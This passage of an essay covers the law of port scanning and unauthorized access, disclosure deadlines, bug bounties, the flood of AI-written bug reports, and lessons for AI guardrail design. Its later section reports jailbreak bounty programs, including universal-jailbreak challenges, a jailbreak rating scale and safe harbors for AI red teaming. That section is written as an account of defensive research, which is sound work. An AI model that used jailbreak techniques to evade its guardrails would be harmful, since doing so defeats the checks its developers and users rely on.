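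The law has since become less favorable to people in Moulton's position. In 2001 Congress added a separate definition of "loss" that includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offense and assessing the damage. A victim of unauthorized access can now sue if the loss reaches $5,000, but courts have disagreed about whether the cost of an investigation counts when the computer was not harmed. On January 21, 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it does in *Moxie Pest Control v. Nielsen*, a case about a company accused of bribing a competitor's sales representatives for password-protected sales data.

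McCarthy, in *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm*, calls this reading circular, since a company can turn harmless conduct into a loss by paying someone to investigate it. Granick made nearly the same point in 2000. In another 2026 case, a court accepted 25 hours of a plaintiff's own time as a loss. *Moxie* would not make every scan grounds for a lawsuit, because the company still has to show unauthorized access. But if a court treated a scan as access, the owner could probably meet the $5,000 threshold with a consultant's bill.

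### Convictions in Finland and Britain

Finnish courts convicted someone who had got no further than Moulton. In November 1998 a 17-year-old scanned every address on a cooperative bank's network, but the bank's firewall kept him out. The trial court acquitted him because it wasn't sure he had done it. An appeals court convicted him of an attempted break-in, and Finland's Supreme Court upheld the conviction on April 8, 2003. *Valuable papers on the legality of port scanning and exploit code* (Huhtinen, 2003) cites the ruling as a precedent.

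The crime required an intention to break in. The judges inferred that intention because the scan was systematic and they didn't believe he had any use for the results except to get in. He said he had been looking for open proxy servers or anything else interesting. An open proxy would have let him use the internet while appearing to be the bank, so his explanation wasn't entirely innocent. But the judges' reasoning could also count against anyone who scans out of curiosity, because a curious person also scans systematically and often has no practical use for the results.

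The teenager also had to pay the bank 75,000 marks (about €12,600) for the kind of cost that Thrash had refused to count. Markku Fredman and Petteri Järvinen, Finnish critics of the decision, asked how a failed attempt could have cost the bank so much.

The British case involved slightly more than a scan. On New Year's Eve 2004, Daniel Cuthbert, a professional security tester, donated £30 to victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami through a charity website. The site was slow and had poor graphics, and he worried that he had given his card details to a fake site. He edited the address in his browser to see whether he could open folders above the ones the site was meant to show. The attempt failed, and he thought no more about it. But his request had set off an alarm at British Telecom, which ran the donation system and had just received his name and address.

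In SCL's *Computer Misuse Prosecutions*, Peter Sommer, the defense's expert witness, describes Cuthbert's case. The logs showed no other attack and no attempt at concealment. Cuthbert had the skills to do serious damage unnoticed, and plainly hadn't used them. But he panicked when the police interviewed him and at first blamed a proxy server at work, which Sommer thinks contributed to the decision to prosecute.

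In October 2005 Judge Quentin Purdy found Cuthbert guilty of unauthorized access under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act. iTnews' *The Cuthbert conviction* quotes the judge's view that "unauthorised access, however praiseworthy the motives, is an offence". Oates (2005), in *Tsunami hacker convicted*, reported that Purdy reached the verdict "with some considerable regret" and ordered Cuthbert to pay a £400 fine and £600 in costs.

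A month later another British judge freed a teenager who had admitted sending more than five million emails to an insurance company that had fired him. The defense argued that a mail server's owner authorizes people to send it email, and that the law sets no number at which email becomes unauthorized. The High Court overturned that decision in 2006, and Parliament rewrote the offense the same year. Still, one judge had convicted a well-meaning man who damaged nothing and another had freed a vengeful teenager who flooded a company's server, which shows how badly a test of permission can work when it ignores both motive and harm.

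In 2004 an Israeli judge, Abraham Tennenbaum, acquitted Avi Mizrahi, who had scanned the website of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, for vulnerabilities. According to Nmap's guide, Tennenbaum wrote that people who check websites this way without malice and without causing damage "should even be praised".

These cases can't be reduced to a rule about scanning. Thrash looked for damage, the Finnish judges looked for a purpose, and Purdy looked for permission. Someone planning a scan cannot know which of these a judge will care about most.

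### What curious people hear when they ask

People who wonder whether they may scan something seldom consult a lawyer. *Just a tool, until you stab someone with it* (Hrle, Milad and colleagues, 2024) examines the answers they get when they ask on Reddit instead. The team searched Google and Reddit and found 36 relevant threads, posted between early 2015 and October 2023. One researcher divided the threads' 467 comments into units of meaning and labeled each unit. A second researcher independently labeled 161 of the units, and the two agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.722, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

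In 23 of the 36 threads, people asked before scanning. Some wanted to look for flaws in their own router or take part in a bug bounty. In the other 13, they had already scanned something and were worried, often because of a slip such as typing the wrong address. One wrote, "now I'm freaking out". In 78% of the questions, the person didn't mention a country or a law.

Commenters gave contradictory legal advice. In about a fifth of 200 pieces of advice, they said flatly that port scanning is legal, in about a fifth that it is illegal, and in nearly half that it depends, usually on permission. They called prosecution likely in 48% of the comments on the subject when the person asking had not yet scanned, compared with 18% when the person already had. The law is the same in both cases, so commenters were probably trying to deter people who had not scanned and comfort those who had.

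Many people argued about scanning by analogy with buildings. Those who thought it legal compared it to checking whether a shop is open or noticing which windows have curtains, while those who thought it illegal compared it to "jiggling a doorknob". Hrle and colleagues point out that ringing a doorbell and trying the knob are both defensible descriptions, depending on the kind of scan, so the choice of analogy mostly reflects the conclusion its user started with. One commenter objected that the law on houses is much better developed than the law on computers.

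The commenters posted 78 links. The most popular was the legal guide on Nmap's website, written by the scanner's author, with 17 links. Only three links went to the text of the CFAA, which is much harder to read. On a readability scale where 70 suits a 13-year-old and anything below 50 is college level, Nmap's guide scored 46 and the CFAA scored −13.5. These commenters have therefore learned more about the law from the guide than from the statute.

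The page serves this purpose well. It tells readers to get written permission, keep scans narrow and see a lawyer about their own situation, and it asks them to stop using the door analogy. It makes at least one mistake, saying police arrested Moulton under the CFAA when he was charged under Georgia law. Hrle and colleagues suggest governments work with toolmakers to put official guidance into pages like this one.

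Thirty-six English-language threads are a small sample, and nobody knows who wrote them or what the people asking did next. In these threads, the practical advice was better than the legal advice. Commenters rarely explained how to avoid detection. They sent beginners to practice sites such as HackTheBox or told them to set up a small lab at home, which a beginner could do without knowing whether port scanning is legal.

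### Laws against tools

Some lawmakers tried to act before a break-in happened, by restricting the tools. Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, in force since August 2007, punishes people who prepare for unauthorized access to data by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit that crime. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act followed in 2008. It covers anyone who makes, supplies or obtains a tool intending it for a computer crime. It also covers anyone who supplies a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" in a crime, even if they don't want that to happen.

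Lawmakers included purpose and intent because a ban on the programs themselves would have covered every penetration tester. But a program has no purpose apart from those of the people who write and use it. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court dismissed complaints from a security company's director, a professor who taught with such tools and a private computer user, reasoning that the complainants were not at risk. It read section 202c as covering a program only if someone developed or modified it for crime and this intention shows outwardly, so being suitable for crime is not enough. Under their guidelines, British prosecutors similarly consider whether people widely use a tool for legitimate work and whether it is sold through ordinary channels.

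These readings protect Nmap very well, but they give less protection to an unknown student's first exploit, which has no legitimate users yet and no sales channel. According to Nmap's guide, some security tool developers gave up their projects or moved them abroad after the laws took effect, and the chilling effect was greatest on smaller tools and those that criminals often abused.

Nmap's creator, Fyodor, had worried about this for years. In *Valuable papers on the legality of port scanning and exploit code* (2003), he described an American case about a program for tracking sports bets, which people could use for legal or illegal bookmaking. The court denied the program free-speech protection, apparently because of how its maker had marketed it. Fyodor asked Preston what this meant for security tools. Preston advised that the safest course was to publish on the internet and have no contact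 with readers, since an author who doesn't know the readers has no reason to know what they are doing. This is sensible legal advice, but it gives toolmakers a reason to learn as little as possible about their users, whereas the hackers who taught beginners in the 1980s had relied on knowing the people they taught.

Export rules caused a similar problem. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries to control exports of weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members, worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments, added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning software designed to evade a computer's defenses in order to take data or run outside instructions. The controls covered systems for creating, delivering and operating this software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. When the US government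 proposed its own version in 2015, researchers protested that "technology" could include an explanation of a flaw sent to a foreign software company, and the government withdrew the proposal. In 2017 the members exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The exemptions depend on what a person is doing with the information, which an exporter can document much more easily than a state of mind.

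### Van Buren and protection for researchers

The US Supreme Court first interpreted the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* on June 3, 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. Prosecutors said he had exceeded his authorized access, but the Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that people who are allowed to obtain certain information don't violate the Act by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. Justice Barrett wrote that the prosecutors' reading would make criminals of millions of ordinary people who broke a computer-use policy.

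Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Barrett's test, "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", under which a person either can or cannot access a system or a part of it. The test helps explorers who have permission to be where they are, because their purpose doesn't matter, but it doesn't protect those who enter without permission, even if they mean well. It also favors the view that a scan is lawful, because a scan finds out which gates are open without going through them. Hrle and colleagues share this reading when the scanner doesn't intend to go further.

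The test is harder to apply to a badly built gate. Suppose a home router's programmers forgot to require a password for the page that exports its settings. A stranger who types in the page's address meets no barrier, although the owner never meant to let strangers in. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* notes that the justices did not explain how someone has to get around a gate. They left open whether a written rule counts as a gate, or only a technical barrier such as a password. In a case similar to the router example, Andrew Auernheimer, known as "weev", went to prison after he and a friend collected iPad owners' email addresses from an AT&T server that supplied them to anyone who sent the right ID number. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it never decided whether collecting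 the addresses was unauthorized access.

The Justice Department narrowed its use of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) on May 19, 2022. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) reports that under the new policy prosecutors "should decline prosecution" of good-faith security research. Under the policy's definition, which Legal News reprinted, the person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer.

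The policy probably would have protected Moulton from federal prosecutors, but they never charged him. A state did, and the policy doesn't bind states or stop companies like VC3 from suing. The word "solely" is also awkward for hobbyists, who are usually motivated partly by fun. EFF, a digital-rights group, called the policy an important step forward but said the Act still needed major reform.

A law gives researchers firmer protection than a prosecutor's policy or a company's promise not to sue. Portugal passed one in December 2025, in Decree-Law 125/2025. Researchers who look for vulnerabilities without permission escape punishment if they go no further than necessary, report what they find immediately and seek no financial gain beyond their normal pay. They may not use phishing, stolen passwords or malware, disrupt the service or alter data. Once the flaw is fixed, they must delete any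 data they obtained within ten days. The same month, Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities. Germany's justice ministry drafted an exemption in November 2024 for people who intend to report the flaws they find, but the governing coalition collapsed two days later and parliament never voted on it.

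Portugal's conditions would have helped the hacker who told Denning that he was afraid to report an account with no password. An outsider can check most of them, such as whether a report arrived and whether the data is gone. They offer little to someone who looks around and finds nothing to report, which is presumably how most curious exploration ends.

### What a guardrail can borrow

The legal line at access and damage is a sensible default for a guardrail when the user is a stranger. A model can explain how scanning and break-ins work, and help with a light scan, without helping anyone enter or impair a system, so the case for blocking a large share of scanning requests, as Anthropic's classifiers do, is fairly weak. Requests to get into a particular system that may belong to someone else, or to disrupt one, deserve much more caution. Damage is easier to judge from a request than permission,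 because code that deletes files or floods a server is usually recognizable, while the text rarely shows whether the user has permission. The legal record is also a reason not to treat an alarm as harm, or a systematic method as proof of bad intent, as the Finnish judges did. But a court sees the logs and hears from both sides after the event, while a model has to answer beforehand. It should therefore tell users that a court might later ask whose system it was, who agreed to the test and what could have broken. It should also say that the law varies by country, and offer a practice target that anyone may scan.

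## How disclosure rules and bug bounties made hacking acceptable

Courts usually ask whether a hacker had permission, but for a long time strangers had almost no way to get it. Someone who found a flaw in a company's software could report it and risk a lawsuit, publish it and take the blame for any attacks, or say nothing. Since the 1990s, hackers and companies have worked out rules for when someone who finds a flaw may publish it, and many companies now invite strangers to look for flaws and pay them for what they find. Under either system, a company can judge people by what they do with a flaw, which is much easier to check than their motives.

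### Secrecy or full disclosure

At first most software flaws stayed secret. Schneier (2001) recalled in *Crypto-Gram* that researchers used to report them only to the vendor, the company that makes the software. After 1988 they often turned to CERT, which alerted the vendor and published the flaw only once a fix existed. Vendors therefore had little reason to hurry, and some threatened the researchers. Researchers responded with full disclosure, publishing the details to everyone whether or not a fix existed. This shamed vendors into acting, but it informed attackers at the same time as users.

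Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, made the best-known case against publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting security flaws. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) listed five computer worms that had done billions of dollars of damage in the previous year. Each used flaws for which somebody had already published such instructions, which Culp called "blueprints for building these weapons".

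Culp had a stronger case about publishing instructions for exploiting flaws than about publishing the flaws themselves. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind Code Red, one of the five worms, almost a month before the worm appeared, so the immediate problem was that administrators hadn't installed it. Schneier also disliked people handing out attack tools. The two mainly disagreed about whether companies would fix flaws the public didn't know about.

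The evidence on that point supports Schneier. Ashish Arora and three colleagues found in 2010 that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. This shows that vendors respond to pressure, but it doesn't prove that full disclosure makes users safer overall, since attacks also tend to start sooner after disclosure.

### How deadlines settled much of the quarrel

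A disclosure deadline gives the vendor a limited period of secrecy. In June 2000 a hacker known as rain forest puppy proposed one on the Bugtraq mailing list. He explained in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000) that vendors kept complaining that "we were never given a chance", or appealing to an unwritten standard of notice, so he decided to write a standard down.

*Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000), written after more than 400 suggestions, gave vendors five working days to reply to a report, though they didn't have to fix anything in that time. A vendor could expect as long as it reasonably needed if it stayed in touch at least every five days. If it went silent, it could expect the flaw to be published. The finder was supposed to help the vendor reproduce the problem. The policy asked vendors to credit the finder but strongly discouraged payment,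 partly because asking for money could look like extortion.

CERT adopted a firmer deadline the same month, announcing that it would publish every reported flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for flaws already under attack or unusually hard to fix (CERT/CC, 2000). It still refused to distribute exploits because, in its experience, they helped far fewer people than their misuse harmed. Later research on attacks largely supports this policy of publishing flaws but not exploits.

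The most influential deadline came from Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to find flaws in its own and other companies' software. It gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In early 2015 it published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had failed to fix in time, and after the resulting controversy it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported.

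Project Zero has kept adjusting its disclosure rule. For its first five years, the team mainly aimed to get patches written faster, according to Willis (2020), a team member. But users are safe only after they install a patch, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it repairs. In 2020 the team therefore began waiting the full 90 days before publishing a flaw's details, even when the vendor fixed it early. Since 2021 it has waited 30 days after the fix instead.

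| What the vendor does | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Releases a patch on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Releases a patch on day 83 | Day 113 |
| Releases a patch by day 104, with a grace period | Day 120 |
| Has no patch by day 90 and no grace period | Day 90 |

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, or 7 if attackers are already using it. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial change to the policy, in which the team names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. The early notice is meant to help companies that build other people's code into their own products and have to pass on the fix.

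By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before Project Zero's deadline expired (Google Project Zero, 2019, since updated). Google's researchers had previously let vendors set the timetable for over a decade, and many fixes had taken more than six months. The deadlines very probably helped, but part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws other people reported, since Google says some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. A hobbyist who sets a deadline has much less leverage than Google.

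Google Project Zero also argues that publishing the few flaws still unfixed at its 90-day deadline barely helps attackers, because it usually publishes only one part of a chain of exploits and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another way in. That argument was stronger when only an expert could build the rest. AI models can now do some of this work, so leaving the exploit unfinished protects users less than it did when Google chose the deadline.

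These policies are forms of coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately and publishes after it is fixed or a deadline passes. Anyone who reported a flaw and waited was treated as responsible, and no longer had to prove good character.

### From free bugs to paid ones

In October 1995, Netscape offered cash for serious security flaws in a test version of its web browser, and merchandise for lesser bugs. Few companies followed until 2004, when Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began paying $500 for critical flaws.

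Meanwhile, brokers had created a market for software flaws. iDefense, a security intelligence company, started buying them from independent researchers in 2002. TippingPoint, which sold equipment for blocking attacks, followed in 2005 with the Zero Day Initiative. Both passed the flaws on to vendors, so a hacker could earn money legally without negotiating with a hostile company. But the brokers' paying customers got a warning or protection before everyone else. Governments also bought flaws, usually to exploit them. Charlie Miller, a researcher who had worked for the NSA, wrote in 2007 about selling an exploit to a US government agency for $50,000.

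At a conference in Vancouver in March 2009, Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov announced that they would give vendors "no more free bugs". They objected that software companies paid employees and consultants to find flaws but expected outsiders to do it for nothing, sometimes under threat of a lawsuit. Google began paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010, and Facebook followed in 2011. Microsoft held out until 2013, when Katie Moussouris persuaded it to offer up to $100,000 for new ways around Windows' defenses. HackerOne, founded in 2012, runs bounty programs for other organizations and handles their reports and payments.

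The US Department of Defense hired HackerOne to run Hack the Pentagon, which lasted from April 18 to May 12, 2016 and covered five public websites. More than 1,400 people registered, and about 250 of them sent at least one report. The first report arrived 13 minutes after the start. Of 1,189 reports, 138 were valid and new, and the hackers earned about $75,000 for them. The whole program cost about $150,000, or roughly $1,100 per valid flaw. Defense Secretary Ash Carter said that hiring a company for a similar audit would have cost more than $1 million, although nobody ran such an audit.

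One participant was David Dworken, an 18-year-old who tested the sites between classes during his last year of high school. He found six flaws, all of which others had already reported, so he earned no money, but he was invited to the Pentagon to meet Carter. In 1983 another teenager, one of the 414s, had testified before a congressional committee after entering government computers. The two probably started with much the same curiosity, but Dworken had permission. In November 2016 the department began letting anyone report flaws in its public websites, without payment. It had received more than 50,000 reports by March 2024.

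### How a bounty turns a forbidden act into a permitted one

A company that offers a bounty first publishes terms that list the systems people may test, called the scope, and the methods they may use. Most terms forbid flooding a service, tricking employees or reading more of other people's data than is needed to prove the flaw. Many programs add a safe harbor, a promise not to pursue people legally for research that follows the terms. Rainforest, which sells software testing, promises in its short *White Hat / Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* not to take legal action against people who give it a reasonable time to fix a flaw and make a good-faith effort not to leak or destroy its users' data. Read literally, the promise covers only researchers who "point out a problem", so it excludes those who look for flaws and find none.

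The hacker then submits a report, which should explain the flaw well enough for someone else to reproduce it. The company triages the reports it receives, deciding which are real, new and serious. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how this worked at curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Seven experienced volunteers and employees shared the work, and someone usually replied within an hour. They quickly dismissed most reports and moved ordinary bugs to a public list. For the few that seemed real, they questioned the reporter, ran the reporter's test code, agreed on a severity and wrote a patch. Assessing a report could take several days. Payment comes last and depends on the result. At Google, a panel sets the reward by the severity and impact of the confirmed bug, so a report that looked urgent at first may earn nothing.

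Daniel Cuthbert was convicted for trying to open hidden folders on a tsunami charity's website. If British Telecom, which ran the donation system, had published a policy allowing anyone to test the site by hand, the same act could have been authorized.

| What Cuthbert might have done | With no policy | Under the imagined policy |
|---|---|---|
| Try to open a hidden folder on the donation site | Unauthorized | Authorized |
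| Try the same thing on another British Telecom site | Unauthorized | Unauthorized, because that site is out of scope |
| Flood the donation site to see if it fails | Unauthorized | Unauthorized, because the method is forbidden |
| See one donor's record, stop and report it | Unauthorized | Authorized, if the policy allows that much proof |
| Download every donor's record | Unauthorized | Unauthorized, because it goes beyond proof |

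What he actually typed belongs in the first row. If the policy had been in force, nobody would have had to decide whether he was a worried donor or a thief, because British Telecom would have permitted the same test by either. A thief who downloaded the records would lose that protection. The charity could not have given this permission alone, because British Telecom ran the system.

Hackers also need permission before they access a system. In 2016 two hackers downloaded data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty program and had them sign agreements calling it research. Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, was later convicted of covering up the breach, and in 2025 an appeals court rejected his argument that the agreements had authorized the access after the fact.

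Vague terms can also put honest researchers at legal risk. The drone maker DJI announced a bug bounty in August 2017 before it had published what the program covered. Kevin Finisterre asked whether the company's servers were included, and DJI told him they were. He then reported that DJI had left the keys to private customer data on a public website. The company offered him $30,000 but wanted him to sign a contract that he thought would silence him and leave him open to a lawsuit. During the negotiations, it sent him a letter that mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Finisterre gave up the money and published his account.

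### What bounties cost and who earns from them

Bug bounty rewards appear cheap for the companies that pay them. In 2013, Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner studied about three years of the Chrome and Firefox programs. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome flaws, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox flaws. Each program cost roughly as much per day as one full-time security engineer, and outsiders found about a quarter of the flaws fixed in each browser. These figures leave out the cost of having people read the reports, which can be most of the work.

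Bug bounty programs rejected most reports long before AI could write them. Facebook received 13,233 reports in 2015 and accepted 526, or 4%. Hack the Pentagon accepted 12%. Some rejected reports, including Dworken's, were duplicates rather than mistakes, but a program still needs someone to check them.

Bounty earnings are very uneven. Ryan Ellis, Moussouris and three colleagues reported in 2018 that a small group of hunters found a large share of the flaws. The seven most productive hunters in Facebook's program averaged about $34,000 a year from it. The top group in a sample of HackerOne programs averaged about $16,500, although some probably also earned money elsewhere. The best-known programs now pay more. Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 people in 2025, according to VPN Central's *Google bug bounty payouts hit record $17 million in 2025*. That averages about $24,000 each,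 but $1.6 million of it came from a single event for testing Google's cloud services, so the typical hunter probably got much less.

*Bounty Everything* (2022), by Ellis and Stevens, is the fullest criticism of this system. They call bounty hunting piecework, because companies pay by the bug and set very different conditions for paying. A hunter may work for weeks and get nothing because someone else reported the flaw an hour earlier. Ellis and Stevens argue that badly designed programs use "a global pool of insecure workers" to support companies that release software quickly and repair it later. The report drew on more than 40 interviews, according to SIWPS, a Columbia University research institute that hosted a launch event. Interviews are good evidence of how bounty work feels, but they can't show how common each complaint is.

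Their other main objection is that bounties let vendors restrict publication. Yuan Stevens wrote in *Report Launch*, a post to a forum about disclosure, that the industry "encloses flaws". Under full disclosure, hackers pressured vendors by publishing flaws. A bounty lets the vendor pay to avoid that pressure, because a hunter who publishes without permission may lose both the payment and the safe harbor. The company can then leave the flaw unfixed without embarrassment, as vendors did in the years before deadlines.

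Defenders of bounties reply that nobody has to take part, and that the earlier alternatives were unpaid work or a threatening letter. Hunters can also choose their hours and don't need a degree or a work visa. In Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money*, Moussouris and Ellis both say that hunters tend to live in less wealthy countries, where a dollar goes further. These are good reasons for a hunter to want bounties, but they don't address the complaint about unpaid duplicates. Moussouris, who helped create several of the best-known programs, partly agrees with the critics. She thinks companies should hire people to find and prevent flaws instead of paying outsiders ever higher prices for single ones.

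The objection about publication is simpler to remedy, because a program can promise to publish. Curl insists on disclosing every report once it has dealt with it, including the wrong ones, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026). Project Zero applies its disclosure deadline whatever a vendor offers, so vendors can't buy its researchers' silence. A curious amateur is likely to do best with a program that has broad scope, a clear safe harbor and a date for publication, even if it pays nothing.

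### When reports became cheap

Bounties worked partly because a report took effort to write. By 2025 anyone could have an AI model write a plausible one in about a minute. Suppose a valid report earns $500 and one guess in a hundred is valid. Each guess then earns $5 on average, which is too little for an afternoon's work but plenty for a minute's. If the maintainers need two hours to check each guess, they spend 200 hours for every real flaw they find.

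Curl started its bounty in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15% of reports were real in earlier years, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, blamed a surge of "AI slop" and a drop in quality even among reports that weren't obviously slop. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users opened new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. Curl ended the bounty on January 31, 2026.

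Reports then fell sharply, but curl had also moved to a different reporting system, so it isn't clear how much of the drop was due to the money. Stenberg suspected that payment explained much of the earlier volume, but his own figures give some reason to doubt this, because reports had not increased meaningfully at other free software projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails.

Curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, and this time most of the reports were good. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the confirmed share at about 15–16% again, although nearly every report showed signs of AI. When asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Good reports were exhausting too. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* later that spring that they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and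 that his wife had become worried about his working hours. About ten arrived each day for several days in October, according to his weekly email of October 24.

That month curl moved partway back toward full disclosure. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from October 26 people should report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that others could help check and fix them. More serious flaws would still be reported privately. He conceded that attackers would have slightly more time to exploit the public flaws and saw no way to avoid it. Secrecy may also protect less than it used to. Curl now gets detailed duplicate reports of the same flaw, and if several researchers' models can find it in a week, an attacker's model probably can too.

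AI developers have also begun sending reports themselves. In November, a scanning service that Anthropic runs for free software projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and decided three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but labelled far too many things as vulnerabilities. Curl had volunteered for the scan partly because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in it. Discoveries like that make it hard for maintainers to ignore the other reports.

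Other programs changed their terms in 2026. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions in the spring after paying out more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026). In March, Google asked for stronger proof in its open-source program. The statement quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) asked for better evidence rather than a ban on AI, despite the headline. Google also shifted its rewards away from flaws that AI had made easy to find and toward those that were still hard to find. It cut Chrome's basic reward for a memory-safety flaw to $500, and researchers told SecurityWeek that some rewards were now ten times smaller. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reported that the top Android reward had risen to $1.5 million.

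The stronger proof wasn't enough, and on October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source program, saying that the vast majority of the automated reports were invalid. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) says that the program had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw and that Google expected to give an update in early 2027. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that the company had spent much of the year celebrating AI bug hunting.

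Curl gets mostly good reports without paying for them, while Google got mostly bad ones when it offered money. That fits the idea that rewards attract guesses, although the two programs cover different software and may count valid reports differently. Asking for a working demonstration still seems the best filter. An honest reporter can build one with little effort now that models can help, and a maintainer can test it without trusting the sender. Stenberg considered charging an entry fee instead, but rejected it because payments across borders are complicated and the fee would keep away some people with real findings, who would probably include curious teenagers.

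### Bounties and safe harbors for AI systems

Companies have also offered bounties for faults in AI itself. In 2021 Twitter offered a first prize of $3,500 in a contest to find bias in the program that cropped users' photographs. The faults were real but weren't security flaws, and the organizers had to decide how to score harm to a group of people.

Jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its guardrails, are closer to ordinary vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that gets answers to a whole set of forbidden questions, against an early classifier system. None of the 183 participants found one in more than 3,000 hours of trying. That system refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so in February 2025 the company put a more usable version online for a week. Four people got through all eight levels of the test, one of them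 with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Counting jailbreaks alone would not have shown that the early system was safer partly because it was less useful.

With Fable 5, Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for jailbreaks that unlock hacking help, and proposed a scale for rating them. Reviewers score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The combined rating runs from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 whatever its other scores. Publishing the scale helps researchers predict what a company will care about and makes it harder for either side to exaggerate.

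Companies still differ in what their bug bounties cover. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes a separate bounty for flaws in its AI products, but Google excludes jailbreaks from it and asks people to report bad answers through the product itself. Someone who assumes one company's rules apply everywhere could easily get into trouble.

The usual penalty for testing an AI model without permission is losing one's account. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that this discourages independent research, because a researcher who checks whether a model will give dangerous answers looks like a user trying to get them. They asked developers to make the familiar promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. They also asked developers to promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, with universities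 or other independent bodies helping to decide who qualified. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder to keep than a promise not to sue them. A company can decide afterwards whether to sue, but it has to decide whether to suspend an account while suspicious requests are still arriving, and a blanket exemption would greatly help attackers. Independent reviewers would help, although a hobbyist without a university affiliation might struggle to get their attention. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorized, to take no legal action over it and to waive terms of service that would forbid it. Like other safe harbors, it covers only systems the company controls, so it doesn't protect someone who uses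 a model to test a bank's systems.

### What guardrail designers can copy

The most useful thing to copy is the written scope. A developer could publish a list of security work that the model will help anyone with, such as testing their own equipment or a public practice machine. Anthropic's published categories partly do this, but they would need to account for whose system it is.

Existing bug bounties could also supply some of the evidence of permission that a chat usually lacks. If a user wants to test a company's website, a model that can browse the web could read the policy on the company's own site to check whether the target is in scope and which methods are allowed. The policy is much better evidence than a user's claim to be authorized, because an attacker would have to control the site to fake it. It is still incomplete evidence, since a thief can cite the same policy. The company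 may also have agreed to testing by strangers without expecting them all to have expert AI help.

Bug bounty triage is worth copying for handling mistaken blocks. A user whose harmless request was refused could send it to a reviewer, who would give a reason within a fixed time and have the classifier corrected. Developers would need to limit the number of submissions, as the curl project's experience shows, but a blocked request is easier to check than a claimed vulnerability because the reviewer already has the full text.

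Designers can't copy the source of a bug bounty's authority, which is the system owner's permission. A company can invite people to attack its own website, but an AI developer can't give permission on behalf of a stranger, such as a neighbor with an unpatched router. A bounty program also pays only after it has seen the report, so a hunter who keeps the flaw or sells it elsewhere gets no bounty. A model has to give its help first, and by the time anyone learns what the user did with it, the developer can only take away the user's account.

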